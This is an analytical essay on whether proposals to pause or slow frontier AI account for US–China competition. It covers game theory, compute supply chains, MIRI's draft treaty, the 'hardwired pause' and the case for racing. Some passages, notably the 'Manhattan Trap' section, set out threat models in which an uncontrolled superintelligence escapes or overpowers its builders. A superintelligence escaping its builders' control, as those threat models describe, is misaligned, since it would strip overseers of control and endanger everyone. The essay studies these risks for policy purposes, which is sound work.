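# How AI safety policy proposals should account for state incentives and competition

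## The proposals, the states that would have to agree, and five questions to ask

For several years, researchers, company heads and politicians have proposed plans to pause, slow or regulate frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many of them fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and doubt that its makers could control it. Their plans depend on governments, because a company that doesn't want to slow down will do so only if the law requires it, and one country's laws don't bind companies in a rival country. These governments also compete with one another for military and economic advantage, and many of their officials expect AI to provide it. Whether the plans properly account for that competition is a question of political economy, the study of how interests and institutions shape what governments do.

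In September 2026, a proposal to slow AI development met opposition from the US president and Chinese state media within three days. On the 12th, Dario Amodei, who heads the US company Anthropic, asked AI developers to slow the rate at which their models improve so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called this pacing and distinguished it from a pause, which would stop the training of more capable models altogether. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, and *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (News, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. On the 13th, a reporter asked President Trump about the idea. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he allowed that some guardrails were possible, but said that the United States was ahead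 of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". On the 14th, the state-owned China Daily called the executives' remarks a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*.

The Chinese editorialists had some basis for their criticism. In his essay, Amodei also urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", a passage that Stan (2026) put at the top of her report, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Yet on the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese standards body published a safety framework in which it warned of one of the two developments that had alarmed Amodei, "recursive self-improvement", the growing part that AI systems play in building their own successors. Officials in Beijing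 and executives in California were describing much the same danger but could not agree on who would lose by slowing down.

### Four kinds of proposal

The plans differ most in how many governments have to act, and in whether a rival has to consent.

Domestic rules don't require agreement from other states, because a government can bind the companies on its own soil. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside each company, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. China already has domestic rules, including mandatory registration and testing of models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges them the most extensive and detailed in the world and finds that they did not dramatically slow innovation, so a state can evidently regulate a good deal and stay competitive.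 But registering and testing a model burdens its developer far less than not training it. Rules on incident reports or legal liability hardly affect competition between states, and a ban on publishing the inner workings of a model may even slow foreign developers more than domestic ones. A domestic limit on how fast capabilities may grow, however, can in practice amount to a slowdown by one country.

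In a one-sided slowdown, a country or group of allies accepts slower progress whatever its rivals do. Amodei's plan for the democracies is one example. Their companies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would help where such agreements raise legal difficulties. The commentary *America First* starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether that country could pace AI by itself. A one-sided slowdown doesn't require a rival's agreement, but its success depends on how far behind the rival is.

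A deal between the United States and China would bind both. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, told American television that he hoped for "mutual slowing". The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the two presidents met in September that together they could give safety work the time it lacks. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, quotes Altman telling Fortune: "This is like a one-page document." But however short the document, each government would need grounds to believe that the other was keeping to it.

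The last proposal is a worldwide halt, which needs the agreement of every state that could host a large training run. In a typical version, the United States and China lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform. The members also track AI chips and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a milder version, in which inspectors in laboratories and data centres could examine the hardware and question the staff, and governments would choose how much to slow down. A wider agreement leaves developers fewer places to move to, but it also requires more governments to sign and comply.

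### Six ideas from the study of cooperation

David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the executives in September that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". The usual reply is that the executives face a collective-action problem, in which each party acts in its own interest and helps to produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. For example, if ten households share a private road full of potholes, each would gladly pay a tenth of the repair but would do better still if the other nine paid, so the road goes unrepaired. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) shows why a common interest is often not enough to make people act on it. It also shows why small groups manage better than large ones, since a single member's share of the benefit may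 be worth the whole cost. This point about small groups deserves more attention in debates about AI, where the group is very small.

Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, used two simple games to ask when states can restrain themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting (breaking ranks) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road would both earn more if both kept their prices up. But each earns more by charging a little less than the other, whatever the other charges, so both cut their prices and earn less.

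The stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story about hunters, looks similar but has a much better solution. Each side wants to restrain itself if the other does, and to defect only if the other does not. For example, two neighbours who agree to carry a piano upstairs on Saturday are each glad to come if the other does. But whoever turns up alone wastes a morning, so doubt alone can keep both at home.

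The two games call for very different policies. Governments in a stag hunt need reassurance, and good information about each other may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance makes cheating safer, so something else, such as a penalty or the prospect of many later dealings, has to make restraint worthwhile. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China chose not to slow down, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. A government would have that worry in either game, so we can't tell from it alone which one the states are playing.

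Jervis's title names a further trap, the security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make another less safe, and the other, unsure of the first state's intentions, responds in kind. Export controls on chips fit this pattern fairly well. Americans who support them call them a precaution, while Chinese state media call them containment. In Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, opponents of the AI race describe the fear behind it, that the country in second place could face annihilation if war broke out against a rival with unassailable AI-powered forces. A government that believes this has reason to speed up even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone.

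States may also care about relative gains, meaning how much they get compared with a rival. If an employer offers one colleague a rise of 2,000 pounds and another a rise of 4,000, and both are bidding for the same house, the first may sensibly prefer that neither gets a rise. Realist scholars of international relations hold that such comparisons can block an agreement even when both sides would profit and neither would cheat. "Whoever wins AI wins" is close to a pure statement of this attitude. Global Times' *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, attributes to Americans the belief that another country's advance is necessarily their own loss. It also presents China as free of this belief, though a state newspaper is weak evidence for that.

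So far we have treated each state as a single decision-maker. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game, in which a government must satisfy both its foreign counterpart and its own domestic actors. A union negotiator is in a similar position, because a deal the employer accepts is worthless to both sides if her members vote it down.

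### Who builds frontier AI, and with what

The kind of small group Olson described does exist in AI. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computation behind notable new models, according to the writer Dror Poleg's tally of a selective database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American companies, though Google DeepMind is based in London. Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the best-known Chinese developers.

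Epoch AI also combines benchmark scores into a capabilities index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The difference looks smaller in Stanford University's AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) reports as showing a 2.7% performance gap between the best American and Chinese models. Both figures can be right, since a small difference in score may represent several months of work in a fast-moving field.

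The months matter more for anyone who wants to slow down. A country's lead is the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's present capabilities, so it roughly limits how long the leader can stand still without losing first place. Amodei hopes that a slowdown might provide "an extra year or two". That is longer than the average gap, so the United States would keep first place only if China slowed down too, by choice or because it lacks chips. If Chinese developers progress partly by learning from American models, they would slow down somewhat in any case, though nobody has measured well by how much. Governments with no frontier developer can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index.

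The gap is far wider in compute, meaning the chips and calculations used for AI. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, excluding smuggled chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%. The article in the Hindustan Times puts China's access to computing power higher, at about a seventh of America's, but access is broader than ownership and may include chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. On either figure, it is striking that China is only months behind. Following takes fewer resources than leading, and American agencies accuse Chinese laboratories of extracting data from American models on a large scale, a method called distillation. China's commerce ministry defends distillation as normal industry practice.

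Few companies supply AI chips because each stage of production takes equipment and experience that a newcomer would need many years to build up. Nvidia designs most of the chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them, along with those of most of Nvidia's competitors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, can make the machines TSMC uses to print the finest circuits. Two South Korean firms and one American firm supply nearly all the fast memory. China's main alternative is Huawei, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Epoch AI also found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. China's disadvantage in chips may not last, and TIME notes that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, so it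 could quickly use a larger supply of chips to produce more AI.

### Five questions

Anyone writing or criticizing a proposal has five questions to answer about each state whose conduct matters.

1. Does the state prefer mutual restraint to racing? If its leaders would rather race and win than stop together, there is no common interest for a treaty to protect. Trump's words in Ireland point that way. But he spoke eleven days before a summit with Xi Jinping, when a public remark may also be an opening bid, and he said in the same breath that critics were raising "things that won't happen". Someone who thinks the danger imaginary will naturally rank racing first. The same person, once convinced that superintelligence could escape whoever built it, would have no prize left to win. An author therefore has to say what each government believes about the risk, on what evidence, and what might change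 its mind.

2. What do its government and armed forces expect to gain from advanced AI, and do they say and act as the proposal assumes? According to the Hindustan Times article, Washington has always seen AI as a possible source of strategic advantage, while Beijing more often speaks of economic gain. If that is so, the same limit would cost the two governments different things. The article adds, however, that Chinese laboratories are as intent on superintelligence as American ones, so Beijing's official language is not a safe guide to what China would give up. Nor does a domestic quarrel always look like one from abroad. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who see in both American camps a single wish to contain China.

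3. Can each side check the other? Large data centres are hard to hide and their chips come from few factories, which helps. A better training method can travel in somebody's head. Inspectors who can see enough to catch a violation may also see enough to copy what they are inspecting, and American officials already allege that China sends spies to unofficial talks on AI safety. Speed counts as well: detection is of little use if the violator can turn a breach into a decisive gain before anyone responds.

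4. What makes states join, and what makes them stay? These are separate problems. A government may refuse an agreement that it would have kept, or sign one that it means to break. China has often asked for looser controls on chips as a condition for talking about AI at all, though an adviser to its government now says that it may drop the link, since Chinese laboratories have done well without. If so, chips have lost some of their value as payment. Amodei would keep them from China while seeking its cooperation. A plan of that sort has to name something else that China would get, or explain why fear of the technology will be enough.

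5. Can the commitment survive domestic politics? In Washington the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted action to slow development. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, accepted "some guardrails" but, within days, ruled out a moratorium because it would hand China the advantage. Over the years Congress has let even narrow attempts at AI rules fall apart, as Superville and Tang note, and a promise by one president does not reliably bind the next. Xi has no such elections to fear. But several Chinese agencies share the oversight of AI, and American veterans of earlier talks complain that the officials across the table had prepared talking points and no authority to negotiate.

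## The case for an international halt

Supporters of a worldwide halt accept that governments compete, but they think no government should want superintelligence. Getting a better fighter aircraft before a rival does gives a state an advantage, but a state that builds a superintelligence nobody can control loses along with everyone else. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises, some about technology and some about what governments believe and want.

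1. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, and nobody is likely to find out before somebody can build one. (Technology)
2. An uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy or permanently disempower humanity, including the people who built it. (Technology)
3. The American and Chinese governments can come to believe both of these things. (Belief)
4. A government that believes them would rather stop than race, provided that its rivals stop too. (Belief)
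5. Frontier AI needs so many specialised chips, from so few factories, that governments could enforce a halt and check on one another. (Technology, though each government must also find the checks convincing)

Governments act on what they believe, so they could still race even if the claims about technology were all true. Over the past few years, advocates of a halt have worked out chip controls in great detail, but they have written much less about how governments would come to share their fears.

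### Two appeals and a bill

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the leading laboratories carried on training. The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. But they wrote mainly to companies, and they didn't explain why one government would hold back its developers while another did not.

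The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, asked for more. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could do it safely and keep control, and until the public firmly backed it. It set conditions that might take decades to meet, rather than a fixed period. The statement is only a few lines long and names no government, so it leaves open who would enforce the ban and who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

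In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Sanders compared AI developers to drivers speeding towards a cliff, who need to brake, not just accelerate less. If the danger is real, stopping makes sense for every developer, but the bill would only stop those in the United States. Its prospects in Congress are uncertain, and even if it passed, preventing superintelligence altogether would require similar restrictions abroad.

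Sanders has also backed a bill, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, that would ban building more AI computing power in the United States and would ban related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Restricting hardware is attractive because an export ban affects other countries whether or not they share Sanders's fears. Krueger's *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) likewise argues that AI can be stopped, but only by targeting chips.

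### The MIRI draft agreement

The most complete plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its executive council, and both would have to consent to every new decision. A technical body would handle the daily work, and either country could veto its actions. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expect the two governments to distrust each other. Each country would also use its own intelligence services to watch for violations.

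The draft limits the computation used to train AI models. It bans any run above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. It also caps further training of an existing model at 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low enough to prohibit a repeat of the training run for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft sets them this low because developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. Historically, the amount needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 today.

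Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much computation goes into them, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, make the same point against Amodei's proposed law. They argue that officials who approve models one at a time can't tell which will prove dangerous, and that the companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval".

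To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a facility declared to the coalition. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Someone with 16 unregistered H100s could train a small model, using 10^22 FLOP, in about a week, but would need two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP of a forbidden one.

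Inside the declared facilities, inspectors would check that the chips run existing models and don't train new ones. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the work to see whether the operator had described it truthfully. They could also restrict the connections between chips, since the training methods used in 2025 need much faster connections than inference. For a medium-sized training run, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve it in writing. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

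The draft also restricts research into better training methods and better AI chips, because either could make the computing limits useless. The paper acknowledges that this is unwelcome and that bans on research are normally a bad idea. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for governments to track through interviews and whistleblowers. Finding a hidden project would be harder, because a state that wanted one would help its scientists hide.

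A halt by the two leading powers would not last if others carried on. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their proposed agreement would therefore give other states a reason to join by letting members buy, make and use AI chips under supervision. Members would by default refuse to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members, and could also stop them from renting chips abroad. A country that still pursued superintelligence would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could act to disrupt the project, and the agreement allows for disabling the chips of a member that keeps breaking it.

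That last power makes the treaty stronger but also harder to sign. Large declared data centres are easier to watch and to disable, and the authors count both as advantages, since a state that expects to lose its data centres has less to gain from cheating. But a government that joined would have to put its chips where its rival could find them. China would also worry about the rule that members could transfer chipmaking equipment to one another only if the executive council agreed, which is meant to stop a country from building up its factories and then leaving. The rule applies to every member, but China lacks the best equipment, so it would need American consent to catch up. The United States would give up its lead in AI, as the authors acknowledge.

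### The hardwired pause

MIRI's plan would let chip factories keep running under supervision, which creates a growing problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) illustrates this with a model of a pause between two leading powers. While both comply, their chip stocks keep growing, so a country that later cheats can pass the frozen frontier sooner. The agreement lasts only while each side would still have time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Scher and colleagues anticipated this, and their draft lets the executive council cap yearly chip production.

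In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper that proposed a more radical answer, a "hardwired pause". Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explained it in an article that appeared in the Indian newspaper Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. The plan has four main parts.

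1. Governments end the production of chips that can train frontier models. They can do this because so few companies supply the chips and the equipment to make them. Even ASML depends on mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that sales of ASML's machines, at $400 million each, are much easier to trace than sales at $40,000.

2. Factories make inference-only chips instead. These are very good at running a finished model but lack the operations that training needs, or perform them too poorly to be useful. They could also be built to run only models that had passed safety tests. In the extreme case, the manufacturer etches one model permanently into the silicon. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, has already done this with a small model from Meta and claims that its chip runs the model 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, though AI Central's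 *Hardwired* notes that nobody had published an independent test. Frontier models are much larger, so the product shows that the idea works but not yet that it works at the necessary scale.

3. Governments register the existing training-capable chips, check that nobody trains with them, and retire them as the new chips arrive. Fithian, a statistician, told Nautilus that most of the old ones should be easy to find, because a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment will tell the tax authorities in order to claim the deduction.

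4. People go on using today's AI models, and probably at lower cost. At the moment it makes little sense to build a chip around one model, since a better model will replace it within months. During a pause the model would stay current and the chip would pay for itself. The authors would also consider setting aside some training-capable chips for open scientific work under international control.

The authors think these steps would change states' incentives. Governments could keep much of the economic value of AI, so they would lose less by stopping. Cheating would also become harder. Fithian says that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, probably took four to six months of training on more than 100,000 chips, and that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A cheater would have to run that many chips for months while pretending to use them for something else.

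Eichengreen and colleagues' third reason is that the states are playing a repeated game. The two petrol stations of the prisoner's dilemma can keep their prices up if each knows that a cut today will start a price war lasting years. Similarly, a government may choose not to cheat if cheating would end an agreement it values. This standard game theory argument works only if there is a next round. A petrol station that could bankrupt its competitor with one week of low prices has no reason to fear a price war, and a government may hope that superintelligence would bring it a similar victory. The argument therefore holds only if the hardware controls slow down a cheat enough for others to respond.

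Holliday, a philosopher, says that the pause could last "maybe 10 years", and the article in Mint puts it at a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency kept improving threefold each year, as in the trend Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given model would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, so a model that once took 100,000 chips to train would take about two. Progress would presumably slow once researchers had few chips to test their ideas on, but it would have to slow enormously for the pause to last a decade. This makes MIRI's restrictions on research look less extreme, and a hardwired pause may well need something like them.

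The plan also treats the two countries less equally than it seems to. People would keep using the models that existed when the pause began, and the best of those are American. The proposal warns that frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulators restrained them. Beijing could etch Chinese models into its own chips, but it would still be agreeing to stay slightly behind for ten years. It might accept anyway if the alternative was to fall further behind.

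### Would a government want to stop?

The main objection to these plans is that they cover how a halt would work in much more detail than why a government would want one. The researchers proposing them largely agree. Holliday told Nautilus that the hardest part was possibly "just the political willingness to do it", and that he and his co-authors studied only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can be confident that the other is pausing. Scher and colleagues write that neither country was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. In terms of the two games, the plans assume a stag hunt and focus on how to reassure each country that the other is pausing.

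They reply that beliefs can change quickly, and that governments will need a plan ready when they do. Holliday points to the recent cyberattacks, some of which investigators have traced to AI, and expects policymakers to consider very different options if an attack cripples critical infrastructure. He also suggests that an American pause might interest China in one. Scher and colleagues would start with less demanding steps, such as transparency measures, and tighten the agreement as political will grows. They believe that leaders who understood the danger would act, and that "even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough".

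Whether a 10% risk of extinction is enough to make a government stop depends on what it expects to win by racing. Suppose, for illustration, that it values the present state of affairs at 0, sole possession of a controllable superintelligence at 10, and extinction at −100. If its rival stops, racing on at a 10% risk is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so the government does slightly better by stopping too. But if it puts the risk at 5%, racing is worth 4.5, so it races.

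A difference of a few percentage points in risk can change a government's choice, and nobody knows how to measure that difference. A government that stops while its rival keeps racing gives up the prize and removes little of the danger.

Experts don't agree on the figure either. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents did not, so a government that would rather race can find respectable advisers who think the risk is lower.

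Someone can believe that AI is dangerous and still oppose a halt, as Amodei does. He has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, yet he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that careful developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. A government could reason in the same way. So before they support a halt, leaders must believe that superintelligence is dangerous, that it would be about as dangerous in their own hands as in their rival's, and that the rival would really stop.

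Advocates have a better answer to the objection that states never give up a valuable technology. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint is more common than people suppose. Her examples include human cloning, the genetic modification of people, geoengineering, and the moratorium that biologists placed on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Many countries have held back from genetically modifying people without any major international agreement, although doing so might have made them more competitive. Grace also doubted that AI is an ordinary arms race, because uncontrollable AI may kill the winner as well as the loser.

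Her examples show that technologies don't develop simply because they would be useful to someone. But in most of them, no government feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage. Biological weapons come closer to that situation, and efforts to restrain them have a mixed record. The United States renounced them on its own in 1969, while the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against them but secretly expanded its programme.

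Critics of a halt prefer to compare it with nuclear arms control. The Washington Free Beacon points out that four more countries have acquired the bomb since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised five nuclear powers. It credits American protection of allies, more than the treaty, with keeping the number down. Scher and colleagues accept that four countries acquired the bomb despite the treaty, and conclude that an agreement on superintelligence must be much stricter because a single failure could be fatal. They too rely on powerful states to make the others comply. The five recognised powers are a harder comparison for them, because the treaty allowed those countries to keep their weapons, while MIRI's draft asks the two leaders in AI to restrain themselves first.

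Agreements between rivals of similar strength are better precedents for that. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each had to retire more than four thousand warheads. They add that a precedent shows only that states can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work. Japan left the naval treaty in the 1930s. Both treaties also limited weapons whose effects governments already knew, whereas a halt to AI would have to come before anyone had seen a superintelligence.

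An international halt is difficult to time. *The Closing Window* (2026) classes states' refusal to accept international verification as reversible, but treats the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to undo. It also finds that governments can track new chips much more easily than chips already sold. These findings favour an early agreement. Yet the disasters that might persuade governments to sign are more likely to come from more capable models, after chipmakers have sold many more chips. Scher and colleagues warn that once a finished model is dangerous to run, inspectors would have to control inference as well as training, and inference-only chips would no longer be safe.

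## The case for staying ahead

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has argued against a halt by saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that he also expected American military power to matter little if China pulled ahead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument behind those words in June 2024, before the present administration took office, in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithms and predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he took to mean AI that can do any remote job, would arrive by about 2027. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow about a year later. Superintelligence would then speed up the rest of science,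 including weapons research, and those who had it would "wield complete dominance over those who don't". He thought that China could compete, partly by stealing American secrets.

Aschenbrenner wanted a healthy American lead partly because it would leave time for safety work. In his chapter summaries, he described controlling AI much smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable technical problem, and he warned that things could easily go wrong during a rapid advance.

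He argues that advanced AI gives its owner a large and lasting advantage, that China will build it whatever the United States does, that nobody can check whether a promise to stop is being kept, and that the world would be much worse off if China built it first. If all four claims are true, an American slowdown is more dangerous than a careful American race.

### Two ideas of winning

People who talk about an AI race mean at least two things. In the strong version, held by Aschenbrenner, the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive and permanent advantage. In the weak version, AI is a very important technology, as aircraft and computers have been. Countries use it to compete for markets and military strength, and a country that falls behind can catch up.

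The Trump administration uses the language of the strong version. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens with a statement by Trump that the country must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Yet the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* counts only three substantive references to China in the plan. The plan's measures also fit the weak version better. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists removing regulatory barriers, approving infrastructure faster, pressing US states not to regulate AI, and buying more AI for government. None of these measures amounts to the "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI that a congressional commission on China recommended in 2024.

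When the White House released its AI Action Plan, its AI adviser at the time, David Sacks, said the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power (Crowdfund Insider, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025). But he has also defined victory in terms of market share, as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

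The two versions lead to opposite policies on chips. Selling AI chips to China would be reckless if a few months' lead could decide who dominates the world, but it may be sensible if winning means that other countries use American technology. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. The versions also affect safety, because a government that fears losing some sales and some military edge can weigh that loss against the risk of an accident, while one that fears permanent subjection will accept almost any risk to avoid it.

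Officials move between the two. IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent* quotes Bessent as saying in May 2026 that China was "trailing substantially". On 8 September he said that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. These statements are consistent, since a country can be well ahead and still dread losing its lead. But *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, suggests that the September remark was addressed to Americans who object to data centres near their homes. A speech meant to persuade them is poor evidence of what the Treasury believes about superintelligence.

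### How well the claims hold up

The claim that the advantage would last is the most doubtful of the four. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) says that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only under two conditions. It would have to arrive as a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy American cities can still deter the United States. Experts disagree about whether superintelligence could overcome deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI could find hidden submarines and missile launchers or make missile defence impenetrable. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence.

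AI also spreads quickly. An article in Lawfare argues that a race implies a finish line and that AI competition has none, because developers rapidly copy what others discover. US government agencies have supplied evidence for this by accusing Chinese laboratories of distilling American models since at least late 2024. If they are right, part of every American advance has been leaking to China for two years. Aschenbrenner would answer that the laboratories therefore need far better security, and that during a sudden leap even a copy a few months old would come too late. So the strong version of the case for staying ahead depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives, which nobody can yet observe.

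The claim that China will build superintelligence anyway assumes that China would carry on even if the United States offered to stop, which no American government has done. China's rapid development of AI is not enough to support that assumption. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, a judgment that has to be checked against what Beijing has said and done. Victor Gao, a Chinese commentator of the Centre for China and Globalisation, said that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and that this was why it was so committed to AI leadership. Gao presents China's effort as a response to an American one, so it may depend on what America does, though an American might take his statement as proof that China won't stop.

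Whether governments can check that promises are kept is a technical question with a long literature. According to the argument for racing, any doubt about compliance is enough reason to reject an agreement. This is true only if a government would lose more by being cheated than it would gain from an agreement that worked.

The last claim, about values, is that democracies should develop AGI before authoritarian states do. Altman and Amodei both want this, according to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). Aschenbrenner told an interviewer that the question was "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] survives" (*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, 2026). Many people who live in democracies will agree. But the claim assumes that whoever builds superintelligence will control it. It also gives Chinese leaders an equally good reason to race,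 and that reason gets stronger the more loudly Americans say that their victory would finish the CCP.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the strong version's assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They find that the same assumptions also imply three dangers that a country would have to get past, one after another, to win.

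1. War. If American superintelligence could neutralise China's nuclear weapons, China would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might try to stop it in time with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, in the hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. 

The paper considers three ways to avoid this and rejects them all. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide the project, but its buildings, energy use and supply chains would reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but it would expect that only in a close race, in which neither side had months to spare for safety. Spying doesn't help, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the results, and China has more reason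 to attack if it can't.

2. Loss of control. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is. They argue that the strong version makes it likelier, because only a very rapid leap would produce a decisive advantage, and a rapid leap leaves little time to develop controls. A race would also push governments to move resources from research on control to research on capabilities.

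3. Concentrated power at home. The company, project leader or officials in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, and could much more easily carry out a coup. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia. They doubt that the United States would remain democratic, especially after a project that it had to run quickly and in secret.

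The first danger is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. He wants a lead long enough to do the safety work, but his own assumptions imply that a lead that long would give China its strongest reason to attack.

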